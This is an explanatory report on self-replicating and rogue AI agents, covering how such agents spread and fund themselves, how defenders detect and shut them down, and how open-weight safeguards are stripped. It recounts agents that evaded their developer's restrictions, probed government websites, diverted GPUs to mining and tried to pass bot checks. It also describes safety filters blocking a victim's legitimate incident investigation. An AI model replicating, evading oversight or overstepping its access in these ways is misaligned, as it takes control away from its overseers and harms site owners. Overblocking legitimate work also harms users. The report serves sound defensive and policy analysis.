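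Now suppose that defenders remove a fixed share *q* of the copies each day. Doubling every three days is the same as multiplying by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, every day. With removal, the formula becomes

copies = (1.26 × (1 − *q*))^*t*

| Share removed each day | Expected copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | 1,024 |
| 5% | 220 |
| 10% | 43 |
| 20% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 0.02 |

In the last row, the copy has almost certainly gone. To stop the growth, defenders have to remove 1 − 1 ÷ 1.26, or about 21%, of the copies every day. They don't have to find every copy at once, but if they stop too early, a single remaining copy can start the process again.

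Assuming a fixed share favours the defenders, because they then clean more machines as the outbreak grows. A team with a fixed number of staff may be able to clean only 50 machines a day. It can keep up until there are about 192 copies, which produce 50 new ones a day (192 × 0.26 ≈ 50). The outbreak reaches that size on about day 23. If the team starts a week earlier, it faces about 40 copies and could clear them within a day, provided it can locate them. If it starts a week later, it faces nearly 1,000 copies that produce about 250 more each day, and it can't catch up.

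The three-day figure is an assumption, and the experiments imply very different speeds. On weak devices such as the television boxes, a model that had to produce 100,000 tokens to set up the next copy would need about three days for that step alone, at 0.39 tokens per second. Palisade's agents, which had data-centre chips, needed only 30 to 60 minutes for each replication. A population that doubled every hour would grow from one copy to more than 16 million within a day, far more than the number of suitable servers it could plausibly reach, so the supply of vulnerable machines would limit its growth.

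Doubling also requires every existing copy to keep making new ones. In Palisade's chain, each copy attacked only one further machine, so three successful steps produced four running copies, rather than the eight there would have been if every copy had continued. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues, the number of infected machines rose roughly linearly at first, then slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets. A network of 33 machines is too small to show what would happen on the internet, but the result does not support the idea that growth would stay exponential for a month.

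### What a copy costs, and what agents have earned

A system that does not steal computing power has to pay for it. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), the evaluator METR treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat, according to a summary by Air and colleagues. Such an agent could use money to pay for new machines after a host has switched off the old ones.

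Air and colleagues give rental prices for the chips they used. Multiplying the hourly price by 720, the number of hours in 30 days, gives a monthly bill.

| Model | Chips | Price per hour | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | $1 to $2 | $720 to $1,440 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | $5 to $8 | $3,600 to $5,760 |

This covers only the chips for one copy running continuously. The bill for 1,024 copies of the smaller model would be about $740,000 to $1.5 million a month. A self-funding system would have to double its income to double its number of copies.

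*Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper from March 2026, defines a self-sovereign agent as one that operates without people, acquires and allocates its own resources, persists over time and adapts. The paper's roadmap starts with agents that are merely tools, moves on to agents that fund themselves, and ends with agents that also replicate. It names automated freelance work, trading and paid online content as possible sources of income, and describes these as becoming more realistic.

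*From wallet to company*, by the company EigenCloud, claims that AI agents are already earning income and paying their own bills, and gives the company's own agent Sovra, a cartoonist, as an example. EigenCloud's *Sovra* says that the agent earns stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency) and uses them to pay for computing. Sovra runs in a sealed part of a processor whose contents the host can't read, and it keeps encrypted backups so that it can restart elsewhere.

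EigenCloud, which built Sovra, has a commercial interest in the idea, and no one has independently confirmed what the agent earns or spends. Sovra may well cover its costs, since an agent that draws cartoons doesn't need to keep a GPU busy all day. But that would not show that an agent could earn enough to pay the $720 monthly hosting bill above, or that it would keep earning if its makers stopped promoting it.

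An agent can lower its costs by giving up some independence. If it buys inference through an API, it pays only for what it uses, but the model's provider can close its account. EigenCloud gives the example of an agent that runs a newsletter and buys API credits. Renting a GPU around the clock to run an open-weight model can cost much more, because the agent pays even when there is no work.

An agent would also need somewhere to keep its money. In AISI's 2025 tests, models had some success persuading simulated people to send them money and handled cryptocurrency well. They failed identity checks, so they would have needed a person's help to use ordinary banks. AISI expected this barrier to weaken as image generators improved.

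An AI system can avoid paying for computing power by stealing it. Guan and colleagues stress that each new infection costs the worm's author nothing, because the victims supply the computing power. ROME, the Alibaba agent that diverted GPUs to mining cryptocurrency, also took its resources without paying for them. But every stolen machine has an owner who may notice and take it back.

Stolen household devices would also provide surprisingly little computing power. 华尔街见闻 relays an estimate based on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that had more than two million members at its peak, most of them cheap television boxes and routers. Two million devices, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, which together would do the work of about 40 H100 chips. Renting that much computing power would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues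 give. A criminal who only wanted cheap inference would therefore have little reason to build such a network. It would be useful mainly to someone who needed a system that others couldn't stop by shutting down a single machine or account.

### Replication in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers have written frameworks that link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs before release. Autonomous replication used to be prominent in these frameworks. By May 2026, it mattered much less in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's, according to Air and colleagues.

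Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger ASL-3, a set of stricter safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made it a "checkpoint", which did not by itself require ASL-3, and version 3.0, from 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 capability thresholds. In 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly moved replication from the categories OpenAI tracks to those it researches, so the result of a replication test no longer decides whether OpenAI may release a model.

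Both companies relaxed these rules while AISI's measured success rates rose from about 5% to 60%. Other thresholds may still catch part of the ability. For example, OpenAI's version 2 still tracks hacking, which an agent needs to take over machines. However, in Palisade's experiment, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were almost equally good at breaking in but differed greatly in how often they produced a working copy, so a threshold that measured only the break-in would have missed that change.

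Each framework also covers only its own company's models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could install a copy of Qwen, but Qwen's weights came from Alibaba, and the model that completed Anthropic's eight-machine test came from Z.ai. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have withheld either model's weights, whatever threshold it had set.

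## Who can find such a system, and who can switch it off?

Anyone who supplies a running AI system with inference, machines or a network connection can see part of what it does and can usually cut it off. For a closed model, one company keeps the records of its use and can also cut off access. When an open-weight model runs on rented machines, the cloud company can stop it but may not know it is running. If the machine is private or hijacked, outsiders usually see only effects, such as strange posts on a wiki, and must trace them to the computer they came from.

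### Five places to look from

| Who is looking | Closed model | Open-weight model on rented machines | Open-weight model on private or hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every request and reply, and the account behind them | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cloud host | The harness, if it runs on a rented server | The customer's account, the load on the chips, the volume of traffic | Nothing |
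| Internet provider or network owner | A steady exchange of encrypted data with the model provider | Which addresses the machine contacts, when and how much | The same |
| Websites the agent visits | Its requests and posts, and a network address | The same | The same, but the address may be a victim's |
| Payment services | Payments for inference | Payments for machines | Nothing, if the operator owns or has stolen the machines |

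The provider's logs are the most informative of these records because they contain what the operator asked for as well as what the model did. In one investigation of an influence operation, OpenAI could read short messages that the operators had asked its model to translate from Russian into German. Some seemed to be about when to post on social media, and others mentioned payments. None of this would have been visible on the sites where the finished posts appeared.

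A cloud host that sells inference by the request has logs much like a developer's. A host that only rents out machines knows who pays and how hard the chips are working, but the load is much the same whether a model is summarising contracts or planning break-ins. A machine's disk can hold far more evidence than these records. CloudSEK, a security company, found a server left open to the internet by the operator of an agent-driven campaign against cryptocurrency wallets. Its researchers copied 142,262 files, including command histories, and used them to find a second server under the same operator's control. Like Fagerland's discovery of the open Cairn panels, this discovery depended on the operator's carelessness.

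Encryption hides the content of most internet traffic, so a network owner sees little more than addresses, times and volumes. An agent that uses a closed model contacts the provider at every step. If the model runs on the same machine as the agent's harness, the only network traffic comes from the agent's use of its tools. Copying the weights to another machine is easier to notice, though a small model is no larger than a downloaded film.

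Websites receive the same requests wherever the model runs, and they sometimes publish records of them by accident. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that showed tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news article. The requests contained one person's access key and the agents' queries about FBI crime data, which anyone who opened the page could read. But a network address identifies only the last machine a request passed through, which may be a rented relay or a hijacked router.

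Payments can lead to a person more directly. The attacker in the campaign that Gambit investigated spent thousands of dollars through OpenRouter, and card payments of that size normally have a name attached. Cryptocurrency payments appear on a public ledger under wallet addresses rather than names, so investigators usually can't link an address to a person until someone exchanges the coins for ordinary money.

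### What volunteers found in 2026

Most of the public evidence about agents on other people's websites came from outsiders without the provider's logs. Reuters reported that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, found the agents on DseWiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent behaviour. The agents had almost entirely stopped posting there two months earlier. The wiki had kept its edit history, so the researchers could reconstruct most of the pages moderators had deleted.

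collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* attributes the roughly 18,000 posts to OpenAI. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, but this is weak evidence on its own because models of all kinds describe themselves as ChatGPT. The visitor records provide stronger evidence. Network addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on the wiki on 21 June, and the agents, which had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, abruptly stopped the next day. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had found the message board and intervened. OpenAI confirmed its role in September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, so the attribution is about as firm as one can be.

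Even in this case, the outsiders had only what the agents wrote on the wiki. They could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested. The agents' written reasoning, which would give more evidence of their motives, was in OpenAI's records.

Within hours of the report, the independent German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave its data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. By 10 September, Axios reported, the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, much of the activity had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers had not connected most of the sites to any company. Other reports that month gave ten or twelve additional sites. These lists probably overlap, so adding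 them would overstate the total. The search also misses agents that don't write like the ones already known.

The research nonprofit Transluce looked at services that agents might have used to reach the web. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identified about 30,000 scans on a web security service, dated between November 2025 and September 2026, that may have come from agents. It graded the evidence by confidence and linked "at least some" of the activity to the groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from a Portuguese web archive. These showed agents probing websites of the White House, several federal departments and agencies in five states, but no case in which an agent obtained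 information that was not already public.

One of those cases shows why attribution is difficult. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. The data they wanted appeared to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a test of web research that Google created. That explains what the agents were doing but not who ran them, because companies routinely run each other's tests. Transluce found the tactics consistent with OpenAI's earlier activity but did not confidently attribute the attempts to it. By then, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, but that general admission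 does not establish who was behind these requests. Transluce told the department about them on 25 September, 100 days after the agents sent them.

Reports also involve other companies' models. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a volunteer's report on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried to get past registration and bot checks during runs of public benchmarks, apparently without success. Another entry, about searches of historical newspapers, lists the model and operator as unknown. Identifying the model would not always identify the operator. GLM-5.2, for example, is an open-weight model with many users, so its name alone doesn't show which of them was responsible.

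*The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) notes that OpenAI's agents were traceable because they had to improvise with public internet services, whereas attackers mostly build their own infrastructure, which leaves fewer public traces. The volunteers would therefore not have the same advantage against a careful criminal.

### What developers added to their own monitoring

OpenAI now has a monitor that checks an agent's whole sequence of actions. Checking each action separately can miss problems that only show up when the actions are combined. Copying a customer list to a temporary folder may be routine, and so may emailing a file to an outside address, but an agent that does one after the other may be leaking the list. The monitor, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), follows a session as it develops and looks for signs that the agent is getting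 round a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it published no detection rates. The replayed failures were also the kind that had prompted OpenAI to build the monitor, so the test is a poor guide to how the monitor would handle new kinds of failure. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School was surprised that OpenAI had not already been monitoring whole sequences, which he thinks should be standard.

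OpenAI wrote in its 20 July description that it had restored access to the long-running model several weeks earlier. At least some internal sessions therefore had this protection while agents in the ExploitGym test were attacking Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology lists a lack of real-time monitoring among the conditions shared by the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Monitoring can help prevent such incidents only if developers also use it during tests and training runs.

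OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a similar check for models used through its API, which reviews a model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The check runs separately from the agent's work, so the agent may complete an action before the check reacts. OpenAI warns customers that the check can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions. Outside testers have also found gaps in developers' internal monitoring.

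On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure for disclosing what its monitoring finds. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain that any employee can flag a case, which safety and alignment teams then place on one of three tracks:

- OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
- If the case needs a minor investigation, the target is twelve business days.
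- Larger investigations, which will usually involve other organisations, take longer and have no fixed target.

An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI can delay releasing details for legal or security reasons. The targets also don't cover the time before someone flags a case, and the earliest of the six incidents OpenAI released with the procedure dated from the previous October, eleven months earlier. Such a rule would have shortened the silence over DseWiki, where people at OpenAI had apparently seen the posts in June, but it would not have helped with incidents nobody had noticed.

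Outside assessors could check whether a company is looking in the right places. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* limits the work to OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

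OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. The scope of an investigation also matters. The three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI in the summer concentrated on one week in July, and Redwood Research states that their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned remedies. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its reports should at least be able to tell what it was not allowed to examine.

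### Would agents with identifiers be easier to trace?

An agent identifier is a label that shows websites and other agents that they are dealing with an AI agent. It may also show which model the agent uses and who is responsible for it. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed such identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), together with real-time monitoring and activity logs. A plain-text label would be easy to fake, so technical proposals usually rely on digital signatures. The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the secret key to sign each request, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses the web for its users, already signs its requests this way.

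The US standards agency NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, and research on their security and identity. A related NIST project covers how an organisation can identify its agents, limit what each may do and record which person authorised an action. That would help the many operators who have lost track of their own agents. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, and this work is for organisations that want to comply.

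A fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home and doesn't want it traced can remove the code that signs requests, because he controls the harness. He could also steal a key and sign as somebody else, and the signature would point to the wrong person until the key's owner cancelled it. A website could refuse unsigned requests from agents, but an agent can operate an ordinary browser, and the site would have to tell its requests apart from those of human visitors, who don't sign anything either. To close that gap, the site would have to make people prove who they are. That is a lot to ask of someone reading a web page, though it may be acceptable for opening a bank account or renting a server.

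Identifiers would help more in cases like DseWiki. If OpenAI's network had automatically signed everything that left its test environments, site owners could have identified the source within minutes, and volunteers would not have needed to compare writing styles. The signature would have to come from equipment that the agents could not alter. Even then, agents that found another route to the internet, as those in the Hugging Face attack did, could send unsigned traffic.

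### Cutting off a system, from the account to the infected machine

The quickest step is to revoke access to the model. A provider that cancels an account or an access key stops every agent that depends on it at the next request. AISI could end its runs quickly because it had started them and knew what was running. OpenAI's staff overlooked a model version in July, which shows that even a developer needs an up-to-date list of its own deployments. But an outside operator can open another account or switch the harness to a different model. If the operator has been using a stolen key, cancelling it also stops the legitimate customer's other software from working.

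If the provider cannot switch the system off, someone has to ask the host to do it. A useful complaint gives the network address and the exact time, because cloud companies reassign addresses between customers. The host then has to find the customer and decide whether the complaint is justified, which can be hard if the customer says the activity was a security test ordered by the target. Before deleting anything, the host should copy the disk, because it may contain the only record of what the agent did. Hosts can switch off machines whose contents they cannot read, such as those running EigenCloud's agent Sovra, but Sovra is designed to restart with another host. Criminals also seek out hosts that ignore complaints.

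If a host refuses, police can seize the servers, but they normally need a court order in each country where the servers are. The last step is to clean infected machines. Most of their owners have done nothing wrong and may not know about the infection.

Police have found and switched off botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under criminal control. One of the largest was Emotet. According to the US Justice Department, it infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, over 45,000 of them in the United States. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took control of several hundred of its servers. Infected computers regularly contacted these servers for updates, so police could replace the criminals' update with their own file. This file cut the computers off from the criminals and, on 25 April, removed Emotet. Emotet reappeared in November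 2021 after its operators rebuilt it with the help of another botnet.

The operation worked because the infected computers received commands from a limited number of servers. Once police controlled those servers, the infection could no longer spread, and the clean-up could wait 88 days. An AI system in which every copy has its own weights and makes its own decisions would not need central servers, so seizing one machine would stop only one copy. The remaining copies would keep spreading during the clean-up. If their number doubled every three days, as assumed earlier, it would double 29 times in 88 days.

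Real systems may not be so independent. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to rely on the few infected machines with GPUs. If defenders found and disconnected those machines, the rest could not plan new attacks until they reached another GPU. The agents in the retail campaigns depended on model providers and control panels, which are easier targets than the machines in people's homes. Either kind of system could still return after a takedown, as Emotet did, because its builders would still have the software and anyone can download published weights again.

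### Who is in charge of the response

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, did most of the urgent work of responding to it and reported the incident to law enforcement. When the company tried to analyse the attack with AI, safety filters blocked its requests because they included attack commands. The Record reports that the company then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while the filters held up its own investigation. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters. Arranging such access before an emergency would save time for other likely victims, few of which are as skilled as Hugging Face at running their own models.

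The government's role was less clear. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had informed it, and the FBI declined to comment. The White House's cyber office had not replied by publication. Officials later tried mostly to establish what had happened. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

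Existing agencies each cover part of this work. In the United States, CISA helps federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators deal with cyberattacks, and the FBI investigates the crimes behind them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handles serious cyber incidents, while AISI studies and tests models. These roles suit a break-in with an identifiable victim but are a poor fit for DseWiki, where agents were ignoring their developer's restrictions but the direct damage was a mess on a disused website. Companies also have internal procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers detecting critical incidents, responding to them and reporting them to outsiders. But such procedures don't give a company the power to direct a foreign cloud host or authorise anyone to clean a stranger's computer.

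Researchers had warned about the lack of preparation before these incidents. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the UK government lacked up-to-date information on AI incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI company, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. The same year, the American research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which treats detection, escalation and containment as connected problems and argues that governments and developers should agree in advance on what counts as a warning and whom to tell.

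In another RAND paper from 2025, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer examines three ways to counter an AI system that has already spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to create electromagnetic pulses, and using specialised software to hunt the system down. He finds none of them dependable, and the first two would do enormous damage to everyone else. Calling a cloud company's abuse desk in the first week would be far easier and do far less damage, provided somebody has noticed the system and knows which company to call.

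## What do access controls achieve, and what is left of them once weights are public?

Access controls limit who can use a model and for what, ideally so that no one has to trace a misbehaving system and contact its host. A company that serves a closed model can apply them to every request. Once it publishes a model's weights, its controls no longer cover people who run copies elsewhere. The remaining limits depend on the model's training and on the companies that distribute and host it.

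### Deciding who may use a closed model

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. This is a form of vetted access, in which a company checks who customers are before giving them sensitive abilities. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they use its most capable models for exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

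Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange with the public version of the model and block any that look like harmful hacking. Classifiers cannot establish why someone is asking, so Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless too. As a result, a person who gets past them will often have unlocked only something harmless.

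This kind of caution also hinders legitimate users. Safety filters delayed Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack, and the company used an open-weight model instead. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) identifies that model as Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

A company can also widen access in stages, as Anthropic did when it held back an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) links that decision to the model's ability to find thousands of software flaws. Staging lets a developer see how a few customers use a model before everyone has it. If the model is closed, the developer can also undo a release, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in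 Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month and which OpenAI cannot recall.

Regional limits are weaker. A provider can refuse customers from a particular country by checking billing details and network addresses, but a customer can pay through a company in another country or connect through a relay. In June 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to check nationality, which is even harder to check than location.

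### The order and the withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The framework would cover models that the director of the National Security Agency judged to have hacking abilities above a threshold. Agencies had 60 days to design it, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

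The order also stated that its section on model releases did not authorise mandatory licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the two models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

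Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening. It also asked Amazon's cloud service, which sold access to the models, to revoke that access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. This showed that the government could get a closed model withdrawn worldwide within hours by writing to one company.

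It is much less clear that the withdrawal made anyone safer. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could check it.

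Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day absence. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security.

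None of this applied to Z.ai. On 13 June, the day after the directive, the company opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service and promised to publish the weights the following week under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Kira Nolan reports in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that Z.ai had trained the earlier GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips. If GLM-5.2 was trained the same way, the US government could not control it through limits on chip exports either.

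GLM-5.2 was weaker than the models Anthropic had withdrawn. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Controls on the strongest closed models therefore give defenders time to repair flaws before a similar model is available to download. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI warns defenders now have less time.

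The voluntary framework has the same gap because, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, it applies only to closed models. The executive order does affect users of open-weight models, because it directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whichever model they use. Prosecution can help only after an attack, and only if investigators can find the operator and bring them to court.

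### Why trained safeguards can be undone

Late in training, when a model has already learned most of what it knows, the developer usually teaches it to refuse harmful requests. This makes the model likely to decline them but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further to comply instead. This takes far less computing than the original training because the model does not have to learn the subject again.

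*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects earlier results on how cheaply a model's safeguards can be removed. In one, researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. In another, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken its safeguards without noticing. Researchers have also used a provider's fine-tuning service to remove protections from a closed model, but the provider can still withdraw the altered version.

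Most people who want a model without safeguards never have to remove them themselves. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of published text models are derivatives fine-tuned to disable safeguards. The version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that an intruder placed on Prime Intellect's servers was publicly available in the same way. In July, CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, reported the first results of a benchmark that measures how far models would help terrorists, and described an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on the modified open-weight models.

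### Attempts to make refusals last

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make this kind of alteration slow and expensive. In some versions, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the attacks have less effect. Researchers often measure the result in steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

The developers of these defences often report that a model withstood thousands of harmful examples or more. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams tested the defences, even the best held for only several hundred steps. Some lasted longer, but these usually did considerable damage to the model's general knowledge and fluency.

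Two prominent defences, TAR and SEAM, were designed on the assumption that an attacker would have to retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple techniques without retraining also defeat such defences, and proposes a training method to resist one of these techniques. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis" in the field's evaluations, because research teams use different attacks and measures, and provides a common set of tests. Developers need such comparisons to choose between defences, since a defence tested only against the attack its inventors had in mind may offer little protection.

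### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can instead try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They removed training documents that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the text in the main phase of training. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

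The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on the biology questions. They remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

The computing power for 10,000 steps costs little. The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Two slightly older H100s rent for $5 to $8 an hour, and at that price 17 hours would cost $85 to $136. Obtaining suitable text may cost an attacker more. The collection the researchers used, along with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues think a comparable attack could require tens of thousands of dollars' worth of data and considerable expert help, though they did not test how much data would be enough.

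Filtering is less useful against an agent that can search the web. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it successfully. The researchers point out that a person could do the same search, so the model might add little. Another defence, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, and it stopped models from using the supplied passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text.

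These were small models, weaker than others of their size, and the tests were multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless topics. The approach also may not work for hacking, the main danger in the cases described earlier. Casper and colleagues call this an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that knew nothing about security flaws would be little help to someone trying to fix them.

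*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still rates filtering among the most durable defences available. The framework, written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, also describes a way to place selected abilities in separate parts of a model, so that the developer can leave those parts out of the public release. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale.

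### Testing the worst version before release

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and measure how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, until it refused almost no harmful requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

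On OpenAI's tests, the modified model did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. On tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" risk. The findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

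OpenAI built the model, set the threshold and ran most of the tests, so outsiders had to trust its judgement at several points. Wallace and colleagues also compared their specially trained model with rival open-weight models that they had not trained in the same way. They acknowledge that this understates what the rivals could do, so gpt-oss may have added less risk than the comparison suggests. But training methods and harnesses have improved since August 2025, and people can apply the improvements to weights they already have.

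The study also gave a less encouraging result on filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made that reduction. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can learn a lot from the half that remains. But it shows that a developer's statement that it filtered the training data means little unless the developer also reports how much it removed and how well the filter worked.

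Few developers publish such tests. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it for harm before release. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, which releases open-weight models, recommend treating the test as a necessary step.

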